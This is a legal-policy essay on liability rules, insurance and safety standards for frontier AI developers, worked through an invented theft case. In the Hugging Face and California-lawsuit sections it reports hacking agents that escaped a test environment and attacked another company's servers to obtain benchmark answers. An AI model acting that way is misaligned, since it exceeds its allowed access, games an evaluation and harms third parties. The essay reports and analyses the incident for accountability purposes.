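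But this argument for strict liability is weaker when the plaintiff shows that the accident was easy to prevent. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. He reasoned that careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. An AI developer could make the same argument against strict liability for an accident that better monitoring would have prevented.

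Under the Third Restatement (2010), an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, and whether it is in common usage depends on how one describes it. Huge numbers of people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. The Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as a common activity, although few companies do it, because their wires reach most buildings. AI companies could rely on that comparison. A plaintiff would answer that almost nobody releases hundreds of hacking agents in a test. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make the "abnormally dangerous" label harder to apply over time.

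The factor about place was written with explosives in mind, which are safer in a desert than in a city. A model that anyone can reach online has no comparable location. Whether a developer tests a hacking model on a computer cut off from the internet is a question of reasonable care, even if one could call that computer the right place and a connected one the wrong place. The Third Restatement drops this factor.

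Value to the community is disputed in a similar way, since the activity can look reckless or indispensable depending on which benefits are counted. Mondaq's article weighs the danger to strangers against the value of the tests that went wrong. A developer would instead point to the value of AI as a whole, or argue that testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself a safety measure.

These factors probably don't support strict liability for the hypothetical theft, because the loss is financial and a criminal, not the developer, commits the theft. Courts have generally refused to hold people who sell dangerous things strictly liable for how buyers misuse them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a handgun case, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to lie in the activity itself. The case for strict liability is much stronger when a developer's own agents cause physical damage during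 a test.

A legislature could avoid these difficulties by listing the dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it could draw the line well. A model that autonomously attacks power grids seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code is, or one that finds flaws in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to cause and how strong the reasons are for releasing them, and negligence law already weighs both factors directly.

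### Who weighs the risk

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however good its safeguards were. The court therefore no longer judges whether they were adequate, and the developer has to judge this itself. The table gives the developer's expected yearly costs in the invented case, which are the cost of safeguards plus the expected compensation. It assumes that every victim sues and recovers in full, that the court applies the Hand formula correctly, and that the developer can pay.

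| What the developer does | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the model unguarded | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Adds package A | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Adds packages A and B | $15 million | $15 million | $17 million |

Without liability, the cheapest choice is to release the model unguarded. Negligence and strict liability both make package A the cheapest choice, so in this case they lead to the same safeguards, and neither gives the developer a reason to buy B. They differ in who pays for the remaining risk. A developer with package A owes the victims nothing under negligence but the full $500 million under strict liability.

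Strict liability also gives the developer more reason to act on information that only it has. Suppose its engineers discover that criminals have found a way around package A, and that package B would now prevent $15 million of expected loss a year instead of $3 million. The developer would save money under strict liability by buying B at once, but under negligence it might not buy B, hoping that no court would ever learn what the engineers knew.

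The two rules can also lead to different decisions about whether to release the model at all. Suppose the model earns the developer $8 million a year before the cost of safeguards. Under negligence, the developer adds package A and keeps $3 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $2 million on average, so it withholds the model. Withholding it is the right result if nobody else benefits from the model, because the model's total costs with package A are $10 million, more than the $8 million it earns.

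But suppose users also gain $20 million a year that they don't pay for. Society would then be $18 million a year better off with the model, but strict liability would keep it off the market. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer that pays for all the harm but doesn't collect all the benefit will be too cautious. General-purpose technologies tend to have large benefits that their makers can't charge for.

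The same thing could happen with individual answers. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used a correct answer about safe medicine doses to harm themselves, it would train the model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for everyone else. Supporters of strict liability, including the economist Steven Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil, reply that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help because each risky answer would still cost the developer money. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which no agency could realistically do.

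Weil also objects that negligence covers only how carefully a company does something, not whether it should do it at all. If current science offers no way to prevent some model behaviour, he argues, a court cannot find that the developer failed to take a precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

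That seems right as a statement of the law, but it is hard for a court to apply. To decide that a developer should have withheld a model, a court has to value everything the model does, which is far harder than estimating the cost of one safeguard. Judges sometimes dismiss such claims for that reason, so Weil's worry is more serious in practice than in doctrine.

Liability of either kind can also discourage a developer from looking for risks. If an internal test finds a 4% chance of a $500 million loss, the report becomes evidence that the developer knew of the risk. Under strict liability, that knowledge doesn't affect whether the developer must compensate victims, but it could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough, and that outside experts or officials need the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly.

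### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for both rules. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. Hundreds of agents running on those models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days to get the answers to a hacking benchmark. Nobody had told them to break into another company's servers. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. Porcaro described the reported data loss as fairly benign.

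Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness if it sued for negligence. A company that tests hacking agents can foresee that they might hack a stranger, and better monitoring might have stopped the attack within hours. Duty and harm are weaker points, because nobody was injured and the losses seem to be mostly data and staff time. Even a complete victory might bring little money, because negligence law compensates for the harm that happened, not the larger harm that the company was lucky to avoid.

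Strict liability would fit the incident better than the invented theft, since the agents belonged to OpenAI and no criminal came between its test and the victim. The lack of physical harm and the evidence of carelessness would still be obstacles, the latter because it suggests that a more careful test might have been safe.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That closely matches Hugging Face's position. The draft would not clearly cover the hypothetical theft, in which the model does what a criminal intends.

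California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without relying on either rule. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly removed protections from experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its internal policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that not all of these were cyberattacks.

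Although the suit is not a negligence claim, much of it concerns whether OpenAI took enough care. According to IBTimes UK, California argues in its nuisance claim that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. The Hand formula suggests a narrower comparison, between the cost of the missing monitoring and the harm it would have prevented. OpenAI could fare worse under that comparison, because it can defend the value of its tests more easily than the value of running them with poor monitoring.

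The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the order matters much more.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

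Showing that other labs have the same problem would not be a complete defence in a negligence case, because labs can share a failing and still be careless. It could even help a plaintiff argue for strict liability. If the world's best-funded labs all have this problem, perhaps reasonable care cannot eliminate it.

No court had ruled on California's claims by the day after the filing, IBTimes UK reported. On 22 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no new step in the case. A ruling on reasonable care may come sooner in Florida's case against OpenAI, filed in June over ChatGPT. That suit includes two negligence counts and two product liability counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

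## Ability to pay for the harm

Winning a lawsuit helps the victims only if the developer has the money to pay them. This suggests another standard, under which a developer may take a risk if it can pay for the harm. A developer's liability cover is the total it can draw from its own assets, insurance and any fund it shares with other developers.

In the hypothetical case, the developer must be able to pay $500 million. Neither package of safeguards changes that sum, because both reduce only the chance of the loss. A developer therefore passes if it has $500 million of cover and fails if it doesn't, whether it uses both packages, A alone or no safeguards. This seems an odd way to judge mitigations, but supporters argue that a developer with $500 million at stake will choose the right ones without being told to.

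### Why a developer that pays should be careful

The argument has four premises:

1. The developer must pay for all the harm it causes.
2. It has enough money to do so.
3. It estimates the risk correctly and tries to keep its own costs down.
4. The payment makes up for everything the victims lost.
5. Therefore, it will buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

If the premises hold, a regulator only has to check that the developer can pay for the harm. It doesn't need to know how likely the harm is or which safeguards work. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI risk with pollution, which also falls mostly on people outside the company. A government can tax carbon because each ton does roughly the same damage. Nobody can measure the damage a particular AI release will do, so Weil would make the developer pay after the harm occurs.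 He adds that regulators can only require safety methods that already exist, while a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to invent better ones.

The first premise requires strict liability, since a careful developer owes nothing under negligence. Victims must also know whom to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that someone whose bank login is stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. Package A prevents $15 million of expected loss a year. If victims traced only a quarter of such losses to the developer, A would save the developer $3.75 million, less than the $5 million A costs, and even a very rich developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

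The third premise fails when a developer is too optimistic. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn of an effect like the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value. The companies most eager to release models may be those that have most underestimated the danger, and the threat of lawsuits won't deter a company that doesn't expect an accident.

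### The judgment-proof problem

A company is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full amount a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this changes its behaviour. A company with $100 million can't lose more than that, so it treats a $500 million liability as if it were $100 million. It therefore spends too little on safety, and it may take up activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

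The table shows the developer's expected yearly costs under strict liability, which are the cost of its safeguards plus what it would actually pay victims.

| What the developer does | Can pay $100 million | Can pay $200 million | Can pay $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the model unguarded | $4 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| Adds package A | $6 million | $7 million | $10 million |
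| Adds packages A and B | $15.4 million | $15.8 million | $17 million |

For the developer with $100 million, package A lowers expected payments from $4 million to $1 million. The developer would spend $5 million to save $3 million, so it doesn't buy A, even though A prevents $15 million of expected losses. The developer with $200 million does buy A, because the purchase is worthwhile for any developer with more than about $167 million. A developer can therefore have enough at stake to choose the right safeguards with far less than the full $500 million, but it would still be unable to pay its victims for most of the harm.

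The developer's assets also affect whether it releases the model. If the model earns $8 million a year, the developer with $100 million releases it without safeguards and keeps an average of $4 million a year, while the victims bear an average of $16 million a year in losses that the developer can't pay for. If the developer could lose the full $500 million, it would withhold the model.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. Under that rule, buying A frees the developer from liability altogether instead of only making liability less likely, so A is worth buying for any developer with more than $125 million. Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for the largest harms. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release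 and $5 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, in which case it would survive.

This only helps if the court can tell what careful conduct was, and the standard was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

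### Requiring insurance

Insurance can supply the money a company lacks, but the companies that most need it have little reason to buy it. The developer with $100 million pays $4 million a year on average if it releases the model without safeguards or insurance. Even with package A, full cover at a fair premium (one equal to the expected loss) would cost it $10 million a year. Four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average costs never buys such cover, and a more cautious one buys it only if it has enough assets to protect.

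A legislature could make insurance compulsory. Full cover for the unguarded model would cost $20 million a year. Package A would cost the developer $5 million and reduce the premium by $15 million, to $5 million. Package B would cost $10 million and reduce the premium by only another $3 million, so the developer would still leave it out.

Real insurers charge more than the expected loss, especially when they are unsure of it. If the premium were four times the expected loss, B would save the developer $12 million a year, and the developer would buy it. An insurer's caution can have the same effect as the disproportion factor in the British ALARP rule. However, it also makes some useful models too expensive to release.

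All of this assumes that the insurer can see whether the developer has installed package A. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by installing A. Compulsory cover could then make things worse. The developer with $200 million would have bought A to protect its own money, but full insurance already protects that money.

A simpler rule would require every developer to hold $500 million of its own. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, objects that such rules can exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. A start-up without $500 million might still easily afford the $5 million expected loss that remains with package A. Shavell's 1986 paper also discusses making a parent company pay for harm caused by its subsidiary. Without such a rule, a rich developer could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary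 with only $100 million.

### What insurers can do, and what they need

An insurer can charge more for a riskier model, inspect the developer's safeguards, or refuse to sell a policy. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of commercial building owners who have installed new roofs to get better rates. Cyber insurers likewise charge less to companies with good security and turn away some with poor security. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a RAND discussion whose participants expected AI insurers to require documentation, testing and monitoring in the same way.

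Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or persuade its investors to put up the money instead, couldn't deploy the model. This partly addresses the worry that developers are too optimistic about safety, because a second company would have to believe the safety estimate and risk its own money on it.

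Insurers need records of past losses to set sensible prices. Car insurers can learn from millions of crashes, but AI insurers have few serious incidents to draw on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), predicts that traditional actuarial methods will struggle with such a fast-changing technology.

Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss, so it averages one claim a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than five claims in a year is about one in 2,000, so $2.5 billion would nearly always cover a year's claims. If all 100 companies rely on the same model and the same flaw causes all their losses together, the average is unchanged, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $50 billion. GovAI considers this a real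 danger because so many businesses depend on a few model providers.

Finally, insurers must be able to observe the safeguards. An inspector can confirm that a building has sprinklers, but finding out whether a model's safeguards will stop a determined criminal takes expert testing, and even the developer may not know. Insurers often test AI systems before they sell cover, but van der Merwe et al. mention that some scholars think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers in general.

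### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun selling policies specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reported that Lloyd's of London introduced cover in 2025 for losses from hallucinations, which are false information that a model presents as fact. Other insurers, including CFC, are adding explicit AI cover to existing types of policy, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

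The amounts are small compared with the possible losses. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million in coverage for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Even if such a policy covered criminal misuse, it would pay only a tenth of the $500 million theft. With a developer's own $100 million, the total at stake would be $150 million, still too little to make package A worth buying under strict liability.

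The largest developers want far more insurance. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that they are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Econofact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not get as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* explains that Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

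Ordinary business insurance is covering less AI risk. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers now carry are "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither mentions nor excludes them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* reports that the broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from a company's general liability policy. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

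The new AI policies may not fill the gap in coverage. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude any system whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and plans to advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on doing so.

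If a regulator required $500 million of insurance today, a developer without large assets would probably have to withhold its model even if it used both packages, which leave an expected loss of only $2 million a year. Weil would see insurers' refusal as a sign that the developer hadn't shown its model to be safe. But an insurer may also refuse because it lacks data or already carries too much similar risk, and neither reason is much evidence about the developer's safeguards. GovAI thinks policies with limits in the billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

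### The nuclear model

American nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of what a reactor accident might cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under the act as since amended, operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they run. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further.

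People have proposed versions of each part for AI. Weil's insurance requirement resembles the first layer, and some industry officials want the government to pay for losses above a certain size. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something like the pool, although its model is the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. If a developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest.

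Friedman mainly argues that developers would start to watch one another. Suppose five developers can each pay $100 million, and one of them causes the $500 million loss. It pays its $100 million and the other four pay the rest. Package A would save the first developer $3 million a year on average, still less than its $5 million cost. But A would also save each of the others $3 million, so they would gain by contributing the missing $2 million or by pressing the developer to install A. They might do this through shared safety agreements, which Friedman would exempt from competition law.

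Developers might also take more risks if rivals paid part of the cost. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. He would divide the remaining cost among companies according to how risky each one is, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. But these measures reflect a company's size more than how careful it is, and installing package A would not change any of them.

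The pool could also fail when victims need it most. A $16 billion fund, the size of the nuclear industry's, would cover the hypothetical theft 32 times over. But the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, after which investors might abandon the industry. The other developers would then have to raise billions as their value collapsed. Electricity companies are safer contributors because people keep buying electricity after an accident.

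Weil objects to the cap because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks this is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the whole risk. He criticises van der Merwe and his co-authors for suggesting Price-Anderson as a model, although they mention it only as an example of how a legislature can change liability law.

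### Punitive damages for near misses

Removing the cap doesn't give a developer the money to pay for a catastrophe. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened. The court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking a dangerous drug. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million.

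This could correct the incentives of the developer with $100 million. If it releases the model without safeguards, there is a 4% chance each year that $400 million of victims' losses will go uncompensated, an expected shortfall of $16 million. With package A, the expected shortfall is $4 million. Suppose criminals also use the model for small thefts, one of which leads to a lawsuit each year. If the court adds the expected shortfall to the award in that lawsuit, the developer's total yearly cost is $20 million without safeguards and $10 million with A, the same as if it could pay for all the harm.

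The method depends on near misses being common enough. If the clinical-trial accident had only a one-in-ten chance, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to pay $2 billion on average. Few companies could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly for dangers that give little warning.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. A filter that blocked petty thieves would end the lawsuits, even if a skilled gang could still get past it. Weil conceded this danger in a reply to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would set higher damages for the kinds of small accident whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely, which gives the court another quantity to estimate.

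Courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, openly or not, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. If the jury put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Developers would also have more reason not to investigate their own models, since a jury could use their internal estimates of the danger to set the award.

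Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that most victims of AI accidents couldn't prove either. State courts or legislatures could change that rule, but the US Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. He has some support in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

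The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event Weil has in mind, because it did modest damage but the same loss of control could have done more. Under his proposal, a jury would have to decide how likely the escaped agents were to cause a catastrophe, and experts would disagree widely about that.

### Harms that money can't repair

The fourth premise, that payment makes up for the loss, is reasonable for stolen money but fails for deaths. American courts mostly award relatives what they have lost, such as the dead person's income and companionship, and not what the life was worth to the person who died. A developer could pay every such award in full and still have too little reason to prevent the deaths. Whether paying would make it permissible to impose the risk is a separate ethical question.

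Some harms give nobody a legal claim. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that its rivals learn from, which leads another developer to rush and release something dangerous. No court would hold the first company responsible for the resulting harm. It is also hard to sue over damage to elections or public debate, because no particular person can show a loss that a court would compensate.

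In the worst cases, no court or insurer would be left to arrange payment. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil's examples of harms that could not be compensated include human extinction and the collapse of the legal system. A developer would pay nothing after either, so the prospect of paying compensation gives it no reason to make either less likely. If package B made extinction slightly less likely, that benefit would not reduce the developer's expected payments or its insurance premium.

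## Best practice and the state of the art

When a developer could never pay for the worst harm its model might do, a regulator can judge its safeguards instead of its ability to pay. Under a standard based on practice, safeguards are good enough if they match those used in the developer's field, so nobody has to estimate the probability or cost of a disaster. But someone has to decide which of the field's safeguards to require, because the most common ones may not be the ones experts prefer, and researchers may already have invented something better.

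### Common practice, best practice and the state of the art

Common practice is what most developers do. The EU's Code of Practice defines two stricter standards in its glossary, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating large-scale risks at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

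Best practice in the Code's sense depends on what people think is best, so it can differ from common practice, which is what they do. For example, most office workers would agree that every account should have its own password, but many reuse passwords.

The providers' own opinion determines what counts as best practice, and the Code's drafters expected there to be only about 5 to 15 providers. A regulator or university researcher who thinks the providers' favourite method is inadequate can't change best practice without persuading the providers. Outsiders can influence the state of the art more easily because it includes research, so a published result could advance it before any provider has used the new method.

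The Code's first recital, an opening statement that guides interpretation of the rules, says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", the stricter of the two standards. A less advanced method is enough when the provider can use it to conclusively rule out a risk. Providers must also adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework and keep it up to date.

Best practice is still enough in some cases. The Code's glossary calls a measure "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer. A provider that relies on a best practice must be able to justify the choice if the AI Office asks. Another recital encourages providers to develop alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient, so the Code doesn't limit them to the methods of 2025.

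### One model, four rivals

Suppose the developer in the invented case has four rivals with similar models. Three of them use package A, and the fourth uses both A and B.

Package A alone meets the standard of common practice, because every rival uses it and only one does more. But it falls short of the state of the art, because a more effective combination already works in a commercial product.

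Whether best practice includes a safeguard can depend on why companies don't use it. Suppose three of a developer's rivals use safeguard A but not safeguard B. If they think B works but costs too much, they accept that A and B together give the best protection, and the developer needs both to meet best practice. If they think B is unproven, A alone may be best practice. Nobody can tell which they believe from the safeguards they have installed. Someone would have to ask them, and a company that doesn't want to buy B has a reason to call it unproven.

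| What the developer does | Common practice | Best practice, if providers doubt B | Best practice, if providers trust B | State of the art |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the model unguarded | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Adds package A | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Adds packages A and B | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless research has moved on |

The last entry is uncertain because a laboratory might have published a better safeguard that no company has deployed. The developer could argue that an untested method isn't yet "suitable". This defence is reasonable in the first months after publication, but it weakens if nobody in the industry ever tries the method.

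None of these verdicts depends on the 1% yearly chance of loss that remains under package A. If the next generation of models were ten times as dangerous, A would leave a 10% yearly chance of loss, but no entry in the table would change as long as the companies' safeguards and opinions stayed the same.

### Arguments for the standard

The best argument for judging companies by their practices is that an inspector can observe them. It is much easier to tell whether a company has installed a filter, hired outside testers or restricted access to a model than whether its yearly chance of causing a disaster is 0.4% or 0.8%. But the inspector needs access to the company, because outsiders mostly see what it chooses to publish. Companies also have a good reason to keep some safeguards secret, since detailed descriptions could help attackers.

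The standard is also feasible. If one company already uses a safeguard, its rivals can't easily claim that it is impossible or premature. This makes the standard fair to developers, which a numerical limit may not be, since nobody knows in advance whether any method can meet it. But if the best known method leaves a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe, a developer can follow best practice perfectly and still impose a risk on the public that hardly anyone would accept.

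Finally, a statute that requires "best practice" keeps up with changes in the industry without new legislation, whereas one that names a particular safeguard may be out of date within a year. If two more rivals bought package B, common practice would shift to A and B, and a developer with only A would start to fail the standard.

Practice can also get worse, as it would if the one rival that uses B dropped it to save $10 million a year. The state of the art is harder to lower, because a method remains known after companies stop using it. For practice to improve, some company has to adopt a better method first. The first company to buy B pays for it alone and raises the standard for everyone, so each company may prefer to wait.

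### The tugs without radios

Since at least 1932, American courts have dealt with industries that are slow to adopt precautions. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. According to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the trial judge had found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers to pick up the forecast, which would have led them to take shelter. Four other tows had turned in to the Delaware Breakwater that day, at least three of them after receiving the forecast.

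The tugs' owner did not supply radios, but could point out that only one company in the trade did. The two tugs in the case, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, had only private sets on board, and these were broken. Hand held the tugs liable anyway. In Whitney's edited text of *The T.J. Hooper* for economics students, Hand concedes that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence but writes that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Industry practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but courts must decide for themselves what care requires.

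Hand didn't need to go that far to decide the case. He also found no general custom about radios, because some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and "the others too slack".

That narrower reasoning could apply to the invented case, where one rival in four has thought package B necessary. A victim could quote it against a developer that has only package A. But Hand also stressed that a good radio was cheap, reliable and a great protection to the tow, whereas package B costs more than the loss it prevents. Leaving it out therefore isn't careless under the Hand formula. The rival's purchase shows that a developer can install B, but not that every careful developer would.

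Some later judges have read the decision cautiously. In *SEC v. Crofters* (1972), quoted on vLex's page on the 1932 decision, a federal court in Ohio said that judges override an industry's custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent. Even on this reading, AI developers couldn't rely on custom for long, because the technology changes quickly.

### What following a standard proves in court

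In court, whether a developer followed a recognised standard is evidence of whether it took care, but it is not conclusive. Doctors are the main exception, since American courts have traditionally judged them by the customs of their profession. Courts have generally not extended this treatment to manufacturers.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No company has to follow the framework, but a court could use it to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. This seems right, though the framework is mostly about how a company should organise its work on risk. It would help a victim show that the developer never assessed the danger of theft, but it would not help much in a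 dispute over whether one safeguard was enough without another.

Following a standard is a stronger defence against a charge of recklessness, which usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers could use a future NIST standard for this defence. It finds that a baseline is already emerging around risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Since punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, this defence could save a developer far more than the victims' actual losses. The paper argues that a developer with weak safeguards should not escape liability by blaming the user who got around them, and that this excuse should apply only to sophisticated attacks.

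*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the radio case to a company's own records. It argues that available safety logs and risk assessments create a duty to act on them, just as available radios created a duty to listen for weather warnings. The comparison works well when staff ignored a clear alarm, but less well when a log held thousands of alerts, most of them false, because a tug's captain had only one forecast to hear.

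### Safe harbours

A legislature can make compliance conclusive by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets certain conditions. Supporters want to reward good conduct and give companies more certainty. A safe harbour can also reduce companies' fear that an honest internal investigation will become evidence in a lawsuit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version designed to reduce that fear. A company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

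Other proposals protect a company in return for meeting a standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act (unrelated to New York's RAISE Act) in 2025 to cover AI products for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, it would give developers immunity from civil suits over errors if they met its disclosure rules. One condition is a "model card", a public document describing the product's training data, testing and limits. The bill's text, on Congress.wiki, requires the card to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a thin card would qualify if every company published one.

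An Illinois bill filed in February 2026, SB 3444, would treat a developer as having complied with its requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill, but Anthropic did not. In PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the lawyer Elena Gurevich warns that such an approach reduces liability to "compliance rituals".

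Kierans and colleagues prefer capping developers' liability to granting them full immunity. Their proposal, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for the nuclear industry, would have a federal body certify developers with good safety practices and limit their liability. Certified developers would still be liable for harm up to the cap.

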